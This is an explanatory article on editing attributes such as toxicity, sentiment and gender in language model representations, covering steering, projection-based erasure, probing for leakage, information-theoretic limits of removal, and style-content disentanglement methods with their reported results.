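# Separating style from content in language models to reduce bias and toxicity

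## What editing one attribute of a language model means

Attribute editing is a family of methods for changing one property of what a language model writes or decides while leaving the rest unchanged. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and attribute editing works on those lists. Researchers have tried it on sentiment, formality, toxicity and the influence of a person's gender or race. Two of its uses are detoxification, which means removing insults, threats and other abuse from a text or a model's output, and debiasing, which means reducing the stereotyped associations in a model or the effect of a person's group membership on its decisions.

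A customer might write, "You idiots, the parcel came nine days late with a broken lid." The insult is the attribute to remove, and everything else is content, including the complaint. A successful edit gives something like "The parcel came nine days late with a broken lid, and I am not happy about it."

An edit meant to remove the insult from a customer's complaint can fail in three ways. It can swap one insult for another, as in "You clowns, the parcel came nine days late with a broken lid", which leaves the attribute unchanged. It can remove the complaint along with the insult, as in "Thank you for the delivery". Or it can get the wording right while a classifier can still detect the abuse from the numbers the model uses to represent the message. Researchers call this third failure leakage, meaning that information about the attribute can still be recovered from the part of the representation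 meant to hold only content. Leakage may not matter if a person reads the sentence and nothing more happens. But if the same numbers feed a later decision, such as which complaints a firm answers first, the customer may still be treated worse because of the insult.

### Representations, directions and probes

A language model computes in stages called layers. A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model uses to encode a text or a token (a word or part of a word) at a given layer. The latent space is the set of all possible vectors of that length. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), vectors in current models usually have more than a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show how an edit works.

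Each message can be drawn as a point on a graph, where the horizontal coordinate measures how insulting the message is and the vertical coordinate measures how strongly it complains. The customer's message is at (3, 2), and the same complaint without the insult is at (0, 2). A direction is an arrow of length one. The arrow pointing right, (1, 0), is the insult direction, and moving a point forward or backward along it makes the message more or less insulting. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached from the origin by scaling and adding a given set of arrows. Here the insult subspace is the horizontal axis, but in a real model an attribute may need many directions.

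Projection measures how much of a vector lies along a direction. A vector **z** splits into α**f** + **z**⊥, where **f** is the direction, α is the dot product of **z** and **f**, and **z**⊥ is the part of **z** at right angles to **f**. For the customer's message, α is 3, so subtracting 3**f** moves it to (0, 2), which removes the insult and keeps the complaint. Steering adds the same fixed vector to every input. Adding −3**f** also moves the customer's message to (0, 2), but it moves the already polite message to (−3, 2).

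The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode human concepts as directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists the usual evidence, including vector differences between pairs of inputs that vary in a single concept. An early example is word embeddings, an older kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News text. The difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker", so one direction captured both a difference that is true by definition and a stereotype. Braun considers the strong form of the hypothesis, that nearly all features are directions, almost certainly false for today's models, but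 accepts that a line approximates some features well enough to be useful.

The graph-paper edit also depended on the two axes being at right angles. Suppose the insulting messages in the researchers' examples nearly always contain a complaint too, so that the arrow they extract tilts upwards, to (0.8, 0.6). Erasing along this arrow moves the customer's message from (3, 2) to (0.12, −0.16), which leaves almost nothing of either the insult or the complaint. The polite message at (0, 2), which contains no insult, moves to (−0.96, 1.28) and loses over a third of its complaint. Researchers call such directions entangled. In a disentangled representation, attribute and content are in separate parts, so one can change without the other.

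To check whether an attribute is still there, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. A linear probe is like a straight line across the sheet with the insulting messages on one side, while a nonlinear probe can be a curve. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeatedly projected gender out of GloVe word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which is nonlinear, still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues call vectors guarded against a class of classifiers when none of them is more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Their edited vectors came close to that standard for linear classifiers but fell far short of it for nonlinear ones.

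A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's representation, but not whether the model uses it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). So a leak in the representation and a fault in the output need separate tests.

### Rewriting, generating and deciding

Papers on attribute editing often fail to distinguish three tasks: rewriting an existing text, changing what a model generates, and making a decision insensitive to an attribute. What counts as content differs between these tasks, so what a safe edit must preserve differs too.

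Rewriting takes an existing text and changes one attribute. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, set three criteria for success: the output shows a different attribute from the original, keeps its content, and reads as though a person wrote it. These criteria often conflict. Systems that preserve meaning mostly do so by changing the style very little, and larger changes tend to make the text harder to read. A safe rewrite of the customer's message loses no facts and invents none, so it must not change "nine days" to "a little".

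*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to score detoxified text. A toxicity classifier gives the probability that the rewrite is neutral. A content score compares the sentence vectors of the original and the rewrite. Fluency is usually approximated with chrF, which counts the character sequences that the rewrite shares with a human-written version. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the products over the test set. Because the scores are multiplied, an edit that does badly on one of them gets a low joint score even if it does well on the others. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.16, although their average is 0.67.

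The resulting scores may not be reliable. Protasov and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings of 20 systems in nine languages and found almost no correlation between chrF and rated fluency in five of the languages, including English. A good rewrite of an insulting sentence often needs new words, which lower its chrF score.

When a model writes freely, there is no original text to preserve, so content means everything else the model would have done, including its grammar, its facts and its behaviour on requests unrelated to abuse. Abuse can turn up in any one of many samples, so an average over outputs can hide it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard test, which uses 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each opening 25 times, and a classifier scores every continuation for toxicity. Researchers report the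 worst score for each opening, averaged across openings, and the share of openings that led to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that share was 48% even for harmless openings.

The classifier behind these figures is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and agreed with it on 80% of them. They also warn that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of harmless mentions of minorities, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. A model could therefore score as less toxic just by no longer mentioning gay people. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*,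 which will make comparisons with past results harder.

In the third job, a model reads a CV and answers yes or no, so there is no offending text to inspect. The answer should not depend on the applicant's race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) distinguishes between instructing the model to ignore the attribute and removing its ability to represent the attribute. A safe edit leaves the answer unchanged when only the attribute changes, and still lets qualifications count. It must also account for proxies, which are features that correlate with the attribute. For example, a CV that mentions Morehouse College, where most students are Black, suggests race without stating it.

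*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a common test for attribute editing, shows how much proxies can reveal about gender. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, trained classifiers to predict the occupation, and compared the shares of men and women classified correctly. One simple word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles. A neural network could still predict gender 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women, and occupation predictions were still more accurate for one sex than the other in some occupations.

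*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a question-answering test that looks for stereotypes in answers. Its 58,492 multiple-choice questions come with either too little information or enough. One passage mentions only that a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organised a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown". A longer version makes clear that it was the 22-year-old, which tests whether a stereotype overrides the stated fact. Bias scores run from −100 to +100, with values near zero indicating little bias (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025). A model that answered at random would also score near zero, so the bias score means little without the accuracy.

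How much gender information an edit should remove depends on the task. To answer a BBQ question about a boy and a girl, a model has to tell the two apart, and an edit that removed all gender information could make that harder. For a similar reason, Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". A hiring decision calls for something closer to complete removal. Even then, Ravfogel and colleagues note, a decision that is blind to gender may fail to meet other standards of fairness, such as equal error rates for men and women.

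### Why edit the representation at all

Instructions and further training can also change a model's behaviour, and the reasons to edit representations instead are largely practical. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, lists several advantages. An edit can work from few examples and adds almost no computation when the model runs. Users can switch it on or off, or vary its strength from one request to the next, and many methods need no retraining. A researcher who believes that a direction encodes toxicity can also test this by moving the representation along it and checking whether the output changes as expected. The survey lists reliability, long outputs, unfamiliar inputs and the control of several attributes at once as areas that still need work.

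A more basic worry is that attribute and content may share the same directions in the model's representations. In *Text Style Transfer*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) treat the separation of style from content in text as an open question. They think it is much harder than in images, because changing a word will probably alter a sentence's meaning, while changing a pixel hardly affects a picture. In their example, restaurant reviews that discuss pizza tend to be positive because most people like pizza, so a method that learns "positive" from these reviews may treat mentions of pizza as part of it.

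More or cleaner data might fix the pizza problem. Whether it would help with toxicity is less clear, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment, and Braun suggests that some of this overlap is inherent in the attributes. The customer's complaint is negative even without the insult, so an edit that pushes a model away from negativity in general would soften the complaint too.

### Separate codes and pretrained models

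One response is to build the separation into the model during training. John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then rebuilds the sentence from it. They divided the vector into a style part and a content part, and added training penalties to keep style information out of the content part and content information out of the style part. To change a sentence's style, they kept the content part and replaced the style part with the average for the target style.

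John and colleagues treated the sentiment of Yelp and Amazon reviews as style. This choice is debatable, because turning a positive review into a negative one changes what the reviewer claims. Content was even harder to define. They approximated it by the words in a sentence, excluding sentiment words and very common ones, so the separation can only be as good as the list of sentiment words. If that list counts "broken" as a negative word, the content of a review about a broken lid would omit that the lid was broken.

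The other approach is to look for the attribute in a pretrained model. Such a model has no built-in partition, so researchers infer one, often by averaging the representations of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. They then edit the model's representations along the resulting direction while it runs. This avoids training a new model but requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring bias in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, but applied their edit only to open models such as Gemma and Mistral.

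Editing an attribute also depends on a guess about how the model encodes it, which may be right for one attribute and wrong for another. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a mid-sized open model, on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction than when they overlapped.

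## Deciding whether the attribute can be separated from the content

Braun's result does not explain why an attribute overlaps with its surroundings. The model may encode the attribute badly, in which case another layer, more examples or a better method could help. Or the attribute and the content may depend on each other in the texts themselves. A researcher should check for this dependence before training anything, because no editing method can remove it.

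Tense is easy to separate from content. Changing "The parcel arrives late" to "The parcel arrived late" alters one verb and leaves the parcel and the delay the same. Formality is nearly as easy, since "turned up" and "arrived" describe the same event. Sentiment is harder because the words that express it depend on the topic. In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) note that reviewers tend to praise food as "tasty" and films as "thrilling".

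The harm in a threat cannot be separated from its content. If a customer writes "Refund me or I'll come to your warehouse with a hammer", the harm lies in what the customer proposes to do, and removing it would delete half the message. Medical text is a mixed case. Deleting every sign of the patient's sex from a note about a woman in early pregnancy with abdominal pain would remove the main clue, her pregnancy. But her sex should probably not affect how seriously the reader takes her pain.

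If nobody first checks whether an attribute can be separated from the content, changing the attribute can change the content too. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, trained a network to rewrite social media posts with a different mood, or as if by an author of another gender or age. A relaxed post about sitting by the Christmas tree and watching Star Wars became an annoyed one about sitting by the computer and watching The Voice. An annoyed post about a speeding ticket became a relaxed one about a haircut and a foot massage. When the network rewrote a man's post as if by a woman, "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking" became "Gotta say that hair makes you look like a Mermaid".

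These examples come from the paper's showcase, and they are not clearly mistakes under its definition of content. Subramanian and colleagues define content as anything in the text that does not depend on the attributes. If relaxed people mention Christmas trees more often than annoyed people do, the tree does not count as content, though someone who wanted the facts preserved would say it should.

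### How much content has to go

Information theory can quantify the problem. Suppose a collection has 50 food reviews, 40 positive and 10 negative, and 50 film reviews, 10 positive and 40 negative. Call the topic U and the sentiment C. Guessing that every food review is positive and every film review is negative would be right 80% of the time. An editor wants a representation Z that is statistically independent of C, so that knowing Z doesn't help predict the sentiment.

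The topic is worth one bit, which is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Let I(Z;U) be the number of bits that Z provides about the topic, and H(U|C) the uncertainty about the topic that remains for someone who already knows the sentiment. Then I(Z;U) can never exceed H(U|C), and the proof takes three steps:

1. I(Z;U) ≤ I(Z;U,C), because Z provides at least as much information about topic and sentiment together as about topic alone.
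2. I(Z;U,C) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;U|C), by the chain rule for information. The first term is zero because Z is independent of C.
3. I(Z;U|C) ≤ H(U|C), because Z cannot settle more uncertainty than there is.

Here H(U|C) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits. Removing all trace of sentiment therefore also removes at least 0.278 bits of the one bit of information about the topic.

The actual loss of information is greater. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, treat the same problem as releasing useful data without revealing private data. For two fair binary variables that disagree with probability θ, they found that Z can keep at most 2θ bits, which is 0.4 bits in the review example. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, get the same figure from a more general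 formula, H(U) − Δ·H(C), where Δ is the difference between the share of food reviews among positive reviews (0.8) and among negative ones (0.2). The formula assumes that the original text determines both topic and sentiment.

A code that keeps 0.4 bits is easy to build. Among the 50 positive reviews, it labels 10 of the food reviews "food" and all 10 film reviews "film", and leaves the other 30 blank. Among the 50 negative reviews, it labels all 10 food reviews "food" and 10 of the film reviews "film", and again leaves 30 blank. Each label is equally common among positive and negative reviews, so the labels carry no information about sentiment. But only 40 of the 100 reviews keep their topic, and the blanks are half food and half film. The 60 blank reviews are all typical ones that praise food or complain about films.

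Zhao and colleagues proved that if an editor instead keeps the whole topic, Z must contain at least I(U;C) bits about the sentiment, which is 0.278 bits here. Anyone who knows the topic can still guess the sentiment with 80% accuracy, whatever else the editor changes. The table gives both extremes, in bits, for other levels of agreement.

| Agreement between topic and attribute | Ceiling from the three-step proof | Most topic kept with no leak | Smallest leak with the whole topic kept |
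|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0.4 | 0.278 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.1 | 0.714 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing an attribute completely can mean losing a substantial part of the content, even when the two are only weakly dependent. If the attribute and the topic agree 60% of the time, the editor could keep all of the topic information by letting the text reveal 0.029 bits about the attribute. Removing those 0.029 bits as well would lose a fifth of the topic information.

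Zamani and colleagues proved that if Z may contain up to ε bits about the attribute, the ceiling rises to H(U|C) + ε. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing at random between two codes can achieve any trade-off on the straight line between their results. This gives a test for a poor edit, which adds the leak divided by I(U;C) to the lost topic information divided by Δ·H(C). If the sum exceeds 1, a better edit exists. In the review example, an edit that leaks 0.2 bits and loses 0.3 bits of topic information scores 0.2/0.278 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.22, so the edit can be improved.

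For graded attributes, Zhao and colleagues measure the loss as variance that can no longer be explained. If toxicity scores and negativity scores have a correlation of 0.6, a representation that does not help predict toxicity can explain at most 64% of the variance in negativity. That loss matters to an editor who wants the customer's complaint to stay as negative as it was.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) applies the bound to everything in a representation X, rather than to a single topic as in the earlier example. A perfect edit keeps at most H(X|C) bits, the information left in X once the attribute C is known. An edit can reach this limit if the groups have the same probabilities up to reordering, by pairing each point in one group with an equally probable point in the other and giving both the same code. The method reached the limit on synthetic data that met this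 condition. When the groups' distributions differed, it still removed the attribute completely but kept less information.

However, the number of bits kept does not show what information they carry. Suppose X contains only the topic and sentiment of each review. Positive food reviews make up 80% of the positive group, and negative film reviews make up 80% of the negative group, so the method gives both kinds of review the same code. The code keeps 0.722 bits, the most the limit allows, but it records only whether a review is typical of its sentiment group and carries no information about the topic. A report on how much information survived an edit therefore needs to specify which information survived.

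All these figures also depend on the collection. If each topic has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the loss in the example falls to zero, so better sampling can solve the pizza problem from the previous section. But better sampling can't help with a threat if the content is what the writer plans to do and the attribute is whether that plan is harmful, because the content then determines the attribute in any collection.

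### Whether the data determine the split

Even if the attribute and content are independent, they can be impossible to tell apart, because many splits may fit the same texts equally well. A split is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling an axis.

Researchers first studied this separation problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures, such as two voices from two microphones. ICA can recover the signals when the mixing is linear and the signals do not follow a bell curve. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that when the mixing is nonlinear, the signals generally cannot be recovered without further assumptions. Text is hardly a linear mixture of topic and tone, so their result is the relevant one here.

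Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Any two or more independent factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, with every new factor depending on every old one. Both sets of factors can produce the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot identify the true set.

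The graph of insults and complaints from the previous section shows why. Suppose the two strengths are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, so that the messages form a round cloud. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the cloud looks the same, so its shape gives no reason to prefer the original axes. But the new axes are (insult + complaint)/√2 and (complaint − insult)/√2, and moving a message along either one changes both its insult and its complaint.

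Locatello and colleagues stress that their theorem covers arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure a method can exploit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. Because the experiments used images, they provide only indirect evidence about text.

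Most attribute editing uses labels, which rule out some wrong ways to separate the attribute from the content. But a label such as "toxic" applies to a whole message, so it may not rule out the tilted arrow from the previous section, which mixes insult and complaint. Steering vectors in pretrained models have a related ambiguity, because different vectors can have the same effect.

Matched pairs provide more. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider pairs of observations with the same content c and different style s. They allow style to depend on content. Their strongest result concerns an encoder g that minimises

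E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two members of a pair. The first term penalises any difference between the two codes, so style that varies within pairs has to go. By itself, that term would also accept an encoder that gave every input the same code. The second term, the entropy of the codes, rewards variety and so keeps all the content in.

With unlimited data, the resulting code is an invertible function of the true content. The proof assumes that content and style generate the observation through a smooth, invertible function, that every combination of content and style is possible, and that every style variable changes in some pairs. The researchers must also know how many content variables there are.

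In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the learned code predicted the true content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect). The R² for predicting style was 0.07 or less when all ten variables were independent. It rose to 0.37 when there were correlations within the content variables and within the style variables, and to 0.80 when style also depended on content. In that last case, even a code containing only content would predict style, because the content was itself informative about style, just as a topic can be informative about sentiment. So finding the attribute in a content code with a probe does not prove that the separation failed, since the attribute may depend on content in the data.

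The pairs also determine what counts as content, because the method treats whatever stays the same within a pair as content and whatever varies as style. If the people who write polite versions of angry messages also soften the complaints, the strength of the complaint becomes part of the style. In their image experiments, von Kügelgen and colleagues found it hard to design changes that left a chosen factor unchanged. A code learned from colour distortion alone predicted the type of object with a score of 0.42, but adding tight cropping raised the score to 1.00.

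### MATTE: letting style depend on content

Pairs are costly to collect, and Yan and colleagues tried to do without them. Some earlier methods assumed that content and style are independent, which "tasty" and "thrilling" contradict. Their own method, MATTE, starts from a model of how a text comes about:

c ~ p(c|u), s ~ p(s|c,u), x = g(c,s).

In Yan and colleagues' model, the domain, such as restaurant or film reviews, affects the content. Domain and content together affect the style, and a function turns content and style into text. The model also defines s̃, the part of the style that the content leaves open. For a positive remark about a steak, the content narrows the choice to words like "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy", and s̃ covers the choice among them. To rewrite a sentence, their method, MATTE, changes s̃ and keeps the content, then works out the style that suits that content. For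 example, it should change the description of an actor from "awful" to "amazing". An earlier system, CPVAE, produced "The guy is very flavorful", which applies a word for food to a person.

The theory relies on sparsity instead of pairs. The text x is a list of numbers, several for each word, and a variable's footprint is the set of numbers it can affect. Yan and colleagues assume that every style variable has a smaller footprint than every content variable. Tense, for example, changes only the verbs. They also assume that g is smooth and invertible, and that the variables' influence varies enough from text to text.

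Their first theorem concerns models that reproduce the distribution of texts exactly and have the right number of content and style variables. Among these, the model with the smallest total style footprint recovers the content, up to an invertible relabelling. Suppose a text is represented by eight numbers, a content variable affects numbers 1 to 6, and a style variable affects numbers 6 to 8. The true style footprint is three, because the style variable affects three numbers. If changing a model's estimated style variable also changed the content, its footprint would grow to eight, so it would not be the model with the smallest footprint.

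The second theorem also recovers the style, under the further assumption that no content variable's footprint contains a style variable's footprint or lies inside one. The search then also minimises the overlap between content and style footprints. In the example, the true footprints overlap only at entry 6. If changing the estimated content variable also changed the style, the overlap would rise to three entries.

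The working system only approximates this. It is a small recurrent network that encodes each sentence in 80 numbers, and it replaces the exact count of affected entries with a penalty on the size of the effects. Yan and colleagues trained it without sentiment labels on texts from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Yahoo, but they used labels to choose the example sentences that set the target sentiment.

They then tried to reverse the sentiment of test sentences. They used a classifier to check whether each rewrite had the target sentiment, and BLEU to measure how many word sequences it shared with the original. The G-score was the geometric mean of the classifier's probability and BLEU.

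| Dataset | Rewrites with the target sentiment | BLEU | G-score | Best G-score of other systems without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 32.4% | 45.1 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Yelp | 34.3% | 50.1 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Amazon | 34.5% | 52.3 | 35.7 | 30.1 |
| Yahoo | 38.5% | 42.4 | 29.0 | 20.3 |

On all four datasets, MATTE had the best G-score of the systems trained without labels, but around two-thirds of its rewrites did not have the target sentiment. A system trained with labels produced the target sentiment in 82.0% of cases on Yelp and 84.3% on Yahoo, but only 36.2% on IMDb. Three human raters ranked MATTE best more often than its rivals, but gave it an average of 1.99 out of 5 for reversing the sentiment.

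The most useful evidence comes from versions of MATTE with parts removed. On Yelp, a version that assumed content and style were independent reached the target sentiment far more often than the full system, in 61.9% of cases, but its BLEU score was 25.7, about half the full system's. So the independence assumption made it easier to change the sentiment but harder to preserve the rest of the text. Adding the sparsity penalty to a version that modeled the dependence had the opposite effect, raising BLEU on Yelp from 49.0 to 56.3 and lowering the share of successful reversals from 22.1% to 13.2%.

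Even a successful reversal of sentiment can change the facts. One reviewer wrote that the buttons on a product "worked exactly one time before breaking", and MATTE changed this to "worked exactly as described". Yan and colleagues present this as a success. The new version does reverse the sentiment, but it omits the fact that the buttons broke.

### Whether toxicity and gender are sparse

The theorems help with detoxification and debiasing only if toxicity and gender each affect a small part of the text. Yan and colleagues argue that this sparsity assumption is reasonable for tense, sentiment and formality, and found that MATTE's style codes separated past-tense from present-tense sentences more clearly than CPVAE's did. They did not test toxicity or gender.

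A single insult can probably be separated from the content. "You idiots" is only two words of the customer's message, and more of the message describes the delay and the broken lid. Sarcasm, contempt sustained over a paragraph and comparisons of people to vermin are much less likely to be separable, because they affect the choice of words throughout.

In English text, information about gender extends beyond names, titles and pronouns. With those words removed from the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, a neural network could still predict gender better than chance. Languages that mark gender on adjectives and verbs spread this information across even more words.

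The assumption can also fail because of the content. It requires every content variable to have a larger footprint than every style variable, but the details that a safe rewrite of a complaint most needs to keep may be only a word or two long, such as "not" or "nine days". If such a detail counts as a content variable of its own, it may well have a smaller footprint than the tone of the message, and the theorem then doesn't cover it.

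### Choosing what to do

If attribute and content are dependent, a researcher can define the attribute more narrowly. "Insults addressed to the reader" overlaps less with negative sentiment than "toxicity" does, and a model can remove the customer's insult and keep the anger. In the medical case, the researcher could aim to remove only the effect of the patient's sex on a rating of her pain. The researcher can then check whether the new definition has reduced the dependence by labelling a sample for both attribute and content.

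Matched pairs are worth writing when a person can change the attribute without changing anything else. This is usually possible for insults, and a second person can check each pair for lost facts. Removing a threat, however, changes what the message proposes, so it makes more sense to block or flag the message than to rewrite it.

Otherwise the researcher can accept a loss and state it in advance. If the attribute and the content to be kept agree in 80% of a labelled sample, and both are evenly split, complete removal will lose at least 0.6 of the content's one bit of information. A partial edit may then be better, provided the researcher also measures and reports how much of the attribute still leaks through. Which texts lose content also matters. In the review example, only typical reviews had their topic blanked, while the unusual ones, such as praise for a film, all kept theirs.

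## Training a model to keep style and content in separate codes

If a labelled sample suggests that the attribute can be separated from the content, a researcher can train a model to store the two separately. Subramanian and colleagues described this in 2018 as the dominant approach to changing the style of a text. The early systems were mostly small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and they usually rewrote short restaurant reviews. They are now obsolete as writing tools, but the tests that exposed their weaknesses apply to any method for removing an attribute.

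Training requires two collections of sentences, such as insulting messages and polite ones, but no matched pairs. An encoder turns a sentence x into a content code z, and a decoder writes a sentence from z and a separate label y, which the researcher supplies to specify the attribute. During training, y is the sentence's own label, and the decoder learns to reproduce x. To rewrite the customer's message about the parcel, a user keeps its z, changes y from "insulting" to "polite", and runs the decoder again.

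The reconstruction loss, L_rec = −E[log p(x | z, y)], is low when the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability. A sentence with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. This loss alone does not separate style from content. If z also records the insult, the decoder can reproduce the message without using y, so changing y may have no effect.

Most systems therefore add a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts y from z. Its loss, L_adv, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, combined the two losses as

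min over encoder and decoder, max over discriminator: L_rec − λ L_adv.

Training adjusts the discriminator to lower L_adv and the encoder to raise it. The weight λ sets the trade-off between reconstructing the text accurately and making the attribute harder to predict. If the two labels are equally common and z carries no information about them, the best possible discriminator gives each label a probability of 0.5, and L_adv is 0.69.

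### What the early systems added

In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) checked the generated sentence instead of the code. Their model was a variational autoencoder, whose training pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve so that a randomly drawn code decodes to a plausible sentence. One part of the code held the sentiment and the rest, z, held everything else. A classifier predicted the sentiment of each generated sentence, and training penalised the generator when this was not the requested sentiment. Training also penalised the generator when the encoder did not recover the same z from the generated sentence.

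The penalty on z was meant to keep everything except the sentiment fixed. With the penalty, switching the sentiment turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, the model paired "the acting is bad." with "the movie is so much fun.", which also changes the subject. The model needed few labels: its sentences had the requested sentiment 85.1% of the time when training used 2,837 labelled sentences, and 70.1% when it used only a list of 2,700 labelled words. All sentences had at most 15 words. Some pairs still failed, such as "he is a horrible actor 's most part" and "he 's a better actor than a standup".

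*Style Transfer in Text* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) put the discriminator on the content code and tried two ways of supplying the style. One model had a separate decoder for each style. The other had a single decoder and joined a learned vector for each style to the content code. Subramanian and colleagues later scored the outputs of both models on Yelp reviews. The model with separate decoders reached the target sentiment in 52% of cases, compared with 18% for the one with style vectors. Copying the input unchanged scored 13%, so the style vector had little effect.

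Shen and colleagues started from the idea that positive and negative reviews should have the same distribution of content codes. When they trained a model with a discriminator that saw only the codes, 48.3% of its rewrites had the target sentiment. They then had a discriminator compare the decoder's internal states across two groups of sentences, negative ones it was turning into positive ones and real positive ones it was reproducing. This raised the figure to 78.4%, because small mismatches in the code no longer grew with each word the decoder wrote.

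Hu and colleagues' model scored higher on sentiment, at 83.5%, but often changed the sentence's content as well. Given "my appetizer was also very good and unique", it produced a complaint about someone's beans, while Shen and colleagues' model kept the appetizer and described it as "very cold and not fresh whatsoever". Human judges considered the whole rewrite successful in 41.0% of cases for Hu and colleagues' model and 41.5% for Shen and colleagues'.

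Equal content distributions are a strong requirement. In the collection of food and film reviews from the previous section, positive reviews are mostly about food, so the codes can match only if they lose some information about the topic. Shen and colleagues also tested a case where the requirement holds by construction. They replaced every word in 200,000 review sentences with a cipher token and trained the model to decipher them using a different set of plain English sentences. The model reached a BLEU score of 57.4, compared with 7.2 for the version with a discriminator on the codes alone and 97.2 for a translation system trained on matched pairs. So even when style and content were fully independent, training without pairs recovered much less than training with them.

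Fu and colleagues' discriminator checked only the content code. John and colleagues added a second discriminator, which penalised the model if the style code revealed the sentence's neutral words.

### Testing the code with a new classifier

In all the systems with a discriminator on the content code, low discriminator accuracy was the sign that the separation had worked. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether this sign was reliable by training a model close to Fu and colleagues' version with style vectors, using seven values of λ. After each run they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the discriminator, to predict sentiment from the content codes.

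| Weight λ | Discriminator during training | New classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.03 | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, the discriminator's accuracy fell by 32 points, while the new classifier's rose slightly. At λ = 10, the discriminator was barely better than chance, but the new classifier still recovered the sentiment 85.2% of the time. A classifier that read the original reviews reached 97.7%, only 12.5 points higher, so the supposedly neutral code still contained much of the sentiment information.

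These accuracies set a minimum on how much information about sentiment leaks into the code. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the sentiment carries one bit of information. A classifier that is right 85.2% of the time leaves at most 0.605 bits of uncertainty, so the code contains at least 0.395 bits about the sentiment. At λ = 0.1 the minimum is 0.69 bits. The true figures may be higher, because a better classifier might recover more.

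Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found the same gap in a classification task. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and used a discriminator to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from an earlier tool that used the author's location and choice of words, so dialect stood in for race. Each label was evenly split, so guessing would score 50%.

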